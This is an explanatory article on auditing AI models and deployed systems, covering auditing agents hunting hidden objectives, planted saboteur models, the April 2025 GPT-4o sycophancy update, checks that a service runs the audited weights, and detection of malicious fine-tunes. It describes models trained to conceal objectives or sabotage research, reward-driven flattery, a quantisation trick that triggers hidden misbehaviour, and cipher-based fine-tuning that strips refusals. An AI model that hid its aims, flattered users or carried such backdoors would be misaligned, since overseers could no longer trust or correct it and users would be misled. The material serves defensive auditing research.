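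AI agents can play an auditing game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Working alone, it found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The interpretability tools and the training data search were both important, but an outside auditor may not have the training data. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

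In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights in a similar way. When auditors had the original model write the user's next message instead of an answer, 1.2 percent of samples revealed something about its biases. When they had it continue a text about an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4 percent did. Both rates fell almost to zero on the replica after its training in concealment.

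The replica's internals were more revealing. An SAE trained on the ordinary Llama model had a feature that was active when the replica exploited a bias, such as by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. It was also active on the documents that had taught the replica about the biases. However, the researchers found the feature by ranking activations on prompts from the replica's own training data, and in the ordinary model it responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry. They are unsure whether a team of auditors would have understood it. When Kocher and colleagues used Diff Mining to compare what seems to be the same model with the original Llama, they found some of the biases, which suggests that a good reference model can make the search much shorter.

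*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from 700 starting instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to judge the models. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for each of the two benign models.

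The agent's summary and average scores identified only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent to sabotage, but that evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts in which all five models sometimes behaved erratically. Anyone using such an agent should therefore read the transcripts it scores as most alarming. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the test doesn't show that the audit would catch a saboteur that hides.

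*AuditBench* trained its models not to confess, and Sheshadri and colleagues' agent did best on them with tools that don't use the activations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) offers a possible reason why agents miss some flaws. In medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age, an agent without internal access tended to succeed more when the model mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). The pattern was similar when the agent had interpretability tools. If current agents mostly find what a model writes down, an automated audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no concealed objective.

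### Where the audited weights and the deployed system come apart

Users interact with a model's weights only as part of a deployed system, which can also include a system prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic found that a new model responded less well than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, and planned to improve the training of later models. A company that uses the same weights with its own system prompt may not get the same improvement, so the better test results apply only where the changed prompt is used.

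Other settings can matter as much. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers more often when users switched on written-out reasoning. A memory function adds text from a user's past conversations to the prompt, so after several months the prompt may contain material unlike anything a tester wrote. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which the same weights and sampling settings produced different outputs depending on the software running the model.

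Compression changes the weights. The most common form is quantisation, in which the developer rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. At four bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights shrinks from 64 gigabytes to about 16. Base-model SAEs still worked fairly well on the compressed models that Gupte and colleagues tested, which suggests that most features survive compression. However, an attacker can exploit the rounding. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of faulty compressed models in public registries, cites work in which quantisation triggered malicious behaviour.

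In a simplified example, a program rounds weights to the nearest multiple of 0.5, so the nearly equal weights 0.24 and 0.26 become 0 and 0.5. Somebody could move many weights slightly across midpoints such as 0.25 and publish a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once a user compresses it. An audit of the published weights would find little wrong, so auditors should also examine the compressed version that people will run.

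### Two safety arguments for one set of weights

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced on 9 June 2026, have the same weights. Fable 5 is open to the general public and has classifiers that detect requests in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards and restricted access to a small number of vetted partners. One audit of the weights can serve both products, but its findings support a different safety argument for each because the products have different safeguards and users.

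If the audit shows that the model can find and exploit serious software flaws, the safety argument for either product cannot assume that the model lacks this ability. The argument for Mythos 5 has to be that the partners will use it responsibly and keep others out. For Fable 5, it has to be that the classifiers stop dangerous requests. Anthropic's tests suggest that the cyber classifiers are extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get around. A defect in the classifiers would undermine only the argument for Fable 5, and a careless partner would undermine only the argument for Mythos 5.

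A product's reach can also add risks unrelated to its capabilities. Because anyone can use Fable 5, Anthropic had to consider whether a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. It judged the overall risk of serious harm from misaligned actions to be very low, though higher than for its models before Mythos Preview. The shared weights make this risk easier to assess, because evidence about the model's aims applies to both configurations.

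The classifiers make the system harder to audit because they bring in a second model. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the most recent Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app tells the user. A company using the API gets a refusal unless it has set up a fallback. An auditor of "Fable 5" therefore has to examine two sets of weights and several ways of connecting them. If Anthropic applied its rule as written, the release of Opus 5 in July changed some of the answers Fable 5's users received without any change to Fable 5's weights.

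Anthropic changed one safeguard even sooner. By 11 June it had replaced the original safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier models and revised the system card to match. In the revised card, the classifier for this use also passes requests to an Opus model. Anthropic deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard because it no longer applied. Part of the original safety documentation was already out of date two days after release, although the weights had not changed.

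The biological tests also needed a bridging premise, because expert testers worked with an earlier snapshot that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing harmful requests. Anthropic did not directly compare that snapshot with the final Mythos 5 but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That is probably true, and running a few tasks on both would have given some evidence for it. Anthropic also thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. The classifiers and the vetting of partners would not help against a thief, so the risk would depend on what the weights themselves can do.

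### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT show how a model can get worse after release even though its developer tests it in several ways. OpenAI explains in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two accounts of the failure, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's answers supportive but insincere. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

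OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates that the company made to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, including reinforcement learning on several reward signals. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in one model. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

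Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small reweighting can be enough to do this. In a hypothetical case, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on the main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
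|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Training favours honesty with the first set of weights and flattery with the second, even though each signal gives each answer the same score in both cases.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users and on answers in high-stakes situations. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. But such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to do well on those same ratings, so a favourable result was less reassuring than it appeared.

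No test in the deployment process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The experts who tried the model by hand were not told to look for it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the good scores and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

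OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users had been given three different systems: the new weights, the new weights with a corrective prompt, and the old weights. OpenAI also saw memory worsen the sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

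Anthropic has suggested that comparing the new model's internals with those of its predecessor might have revealed the sycophancy before launch. That is plausible but untested. OpenAI's accounts mention no such comparison, and outsiders don't have the two sets of weights. In a fair test, auditors would receive several unlabelled pairs of models, most separated by harmless updates and one by the April update. The test would measure how often they flagged the April pair and how often they flagged a harmless one. The April pair would have to be the earlier release and the model with all the adjustments combined, because each adjustment had looked fine separately.

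Even a successful test would not show that OpenAI would have stopped the release. The company's testers had already warned it, and it decided that favourable numbers outweighed their warning. A diff showing that a feature for praise had become stronger would have been another warning, and the company could have replied that users like a warmer model. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. That promise addresses how the company makes launch decisions, whereas a better audit tool would have left the decision to the same people.

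### Confirming that the released model is the audited one

A repeat audit should begin by checking whether the service still runs the weights examined in the earlier audit, because the old findings have little value if it doesn't. The developer can check this easily with a hash function, which turns the weight file into a short string that changes if even one weight does. The auditors record this string when they finish and compare it with the hash of the released file. They should also record the system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the tools, the reasoning and memory settings, and any fallback model.

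Auditing the deployed system is harder when the model runs on someone else's computers. Gao and colleagues found in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) that a third of the Llama services they audited deviated from the reference weights. Compression is one possible cause and may be harmless, but an audit of the original weights would not cover the compressed ones.

A customer can test whether a provider has substituted a different model without access to the provider's systems. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes collecting one answer per prompt from the service and ranking it among answers that the auditor generates with a trusted copy of the expected model. If the auditor generates 99 answers and the service runs the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Over many prompts, ranks that bunch together indicate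 a different model. The paper applies this test to a case where a four-bit version of a Gemma model replaces the original.

Such tests work best against careless providers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that tests on text alone become much weaker when a provider sends only a random share of requests to the substitute. Tests on token probabilities are more sensitive and can detect even compression or a small version change, but the provider has to disclose the probabilities and the auditor needs a reference copy of the model. Customers of a closed model have no such copy, so they need something like a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that can certify what code and weights it has loaded. This certification gives strong assurance only if someone has also published the hashes of the audited weights and opened the surrounding software to inspection.

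### Deciding what to repeat

Once the auditors know what is running, they can list how it differs from the last system they audited in full, which may be several updates old. The type of change determines which findings they can keep for now.

| Change | What may carry over | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, filter or fallback model | Findings about mechanisms in the main model's weights | Harmful and ordinary requests sent through the whole system |
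| New tool, memory function or reasoning mode | Findings about stored knowledge | Long tasks using the new function, and the readings of important features on them |
| Compression or new serving software | Most findings, if both versions agree | The same prompts on both versions, including rare and harmful ones |
| More post-training | Findings about inherited mechanisms that pass a new test | The fixed measurements used on training snapshots, then a difference audit |
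| New base model | Very little about mechanisms | A full audit |
| Return to an earlier version | The earlier audit, if the whole system goes back | The hash and all recorded settings |

The checks in the last column are short, so they can miss rare behaviours. If a harmful behaviour occurs in 1 percent of answers and the auditors send 300 independent prompts, the chance that they never see it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers, they would need about 3,000 prompts to have the same chance of missing it. If a behaviour occurs only after a trigger phrase, no number of prompts without that phrase will reveal it.

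The auditors then return to the written safety argument and mark every premise that the change could affect. Adding a filter does not change the weights, so the developer can keep the claim that they contain no hidden objective. If the developer has given the model a code-execution tool, any premise that the model can only write text is now false, however well the checks went. After further post-training, the auditors must search again for any mechanism that the argument assumes is absent.

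Under this procedure, the April update's new reward from user ratings would have counted as "more post-training" and needed a difference audit as well as the usual tests. The procedure would also have led auditors to ask which behaviours such a reward might encourage. They could have answered that without interpretability tools, and a few hundred prompts testing for flattery might have been enough.

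Developers often use coarser triggers. An update like the April one would probably fall below the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which is about 10 percent of the pretraining compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a published risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed publicly. That threshold is sensible for catastrophic misuse, but it would miss an update that makes a model more flattering but no more capable. A safety case can avoid relying on any single threshold by listing the changes that would invalidate it and setting an expiry date in case none occurs.

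Legal duties may add other triggers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses rules that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act. The announcement from OpenAI (2026) lists model reporting, incident response and framework updates among the subjects covered. It doesn't specify which changes to a model require a new report, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular update complied. The auditor has to check the official text in force in each place where the developer offers the model, and the developer should add the legal triggers and deadlines to its own list.

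### Auditing models that customers have fine-tuned

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and others publish the weights for anyone to train further. An audit of the original model may then be weak evidence about the versions trained from it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on harmless data and ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity made it answer arbitrary harmful questions.

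Screening the training data doesn't reliably prevent this, because every example can look harmless. In one attack, the customer teaches the model a cipher and writes all the harmful training examples in it, leaving only harmless ones readable. The finished model refuses dangerous requests unless they are written in the cipher, so an ordinary safety test reveals little wrong with it.

Egler and colleagues gave an AI agent the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. In an attack that used a cipher, the agent read three examples, worked out the code, and sent both models the same encoded request. The original model did not understand the request, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in cipher. The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, auditing each one 20 times with each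 set of tools.

| Tools | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions to both models, and a safety test adapted to the attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus data summaries and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The paper's main result, in the last row, depends heavily on a single audit. Each set of tools was used in 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means one false alarm. Allowing that one raises detection from 6.2 to 56.2 percent. The middle row has a slightly lower maximum but depends much less on one case. The 100 audits also covered only five models, which can't represent the variety of things customers do. Egler and colleagues note that some alarms about harmless fine-tunes reflect real weaknesses that the customer introduced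 by accident.

False alarms matter a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are malicious. At the rates in the last row, the agent flags about 56 of the malicious jobs and 999 of the harmless ones, so only about one flagged job in 19 is an attack. The flags could still help choose which jobs a person should review, but they would be a poor basis for blocking customers automatically. The provider would need another safeguard, such as monitoring the model in use, for the about 44 attacks the agent misses.

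For published weights, auditors usually can't see the training data. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, propose a method called TRACE that needs only the weights of the descendant and of a trusted base. ("Base" here means the model before the customer's fine-tuning, which has usually had post-training already.) The method has four steps:

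1. Fine-tune copies of the trusted model on answers that comply with harmful requests, others on refusals, and others on ordinary tasks.
2. Subtract the trusted model's weights from each copy. Average the differences within each group to get a typical harmful update *μ*_C and, by combining the other two groups equally, a typical harmless one *μ*_N.
3. Subtract the trusted model's weights from the unknown descendant to get its update Δ*W*, and find the amounts *a* and *b*, neither below zero, for which *aμ*_C + *bμ*_N comes closest to Δ*W*.
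4. Calculate the score *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If an update equals 0.3 times the typical harmful update plus 0.9 times the harmless one, its score is 0.3 ÷ 1.2 = 0.25. The score shows where the update lies between the two references. It does not mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful.

TRACE separated harmful from harmless fine-tunes with AUROC values between 0.91 and 1.00 in four settings (0.5 is chance). In the most informative setting, the two models were trained on the same harmful requests, and their training data differed only in whether the answers complied or refused. The AUROC was 0.99, so TRACE seems to detect what the model learned to do and not just the subject of its training data. Attacks also succeeded more often on models with higher TRACE scores. Auditors would still have to choose a threshold and measure how often it falsely flags ordinary fine-tunes, because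 an AUROC value doesn't determine either.

TRACE did badly on backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when it sees a trigger phrase. The backdoors worked almost every time with the trigger, but the models gave toxic answers to fewer than 1 percent of ordinary prompts. TRACE's AUROC was 0.23, well below chance, so it tended to rank backdoored models as safer than harmless ones. The AUROC rose to 0.72 after the researchers added 24 examples of backdoored updates for each base model. An auditor therefore needs examples of the kind of attack being tested for, and a new kind may still look safe. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 32 billion weights, and left reinforcement learning and multi-stage training to future work.

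Like other difference audits, both methods depend on a trusted starting model. Egler and colleagues assume that it was harmless, and TRACE subtracts its weights, so a descendant of an already dangerous model can get a low risk score. Auditors should first check the starting model's hash to confirm that it is the audited one, since a publisher may have used a different version from the one it names. They should also repeat any test that the original model passed only by refusing, because refusal is the behavior these attacks remove most easily.
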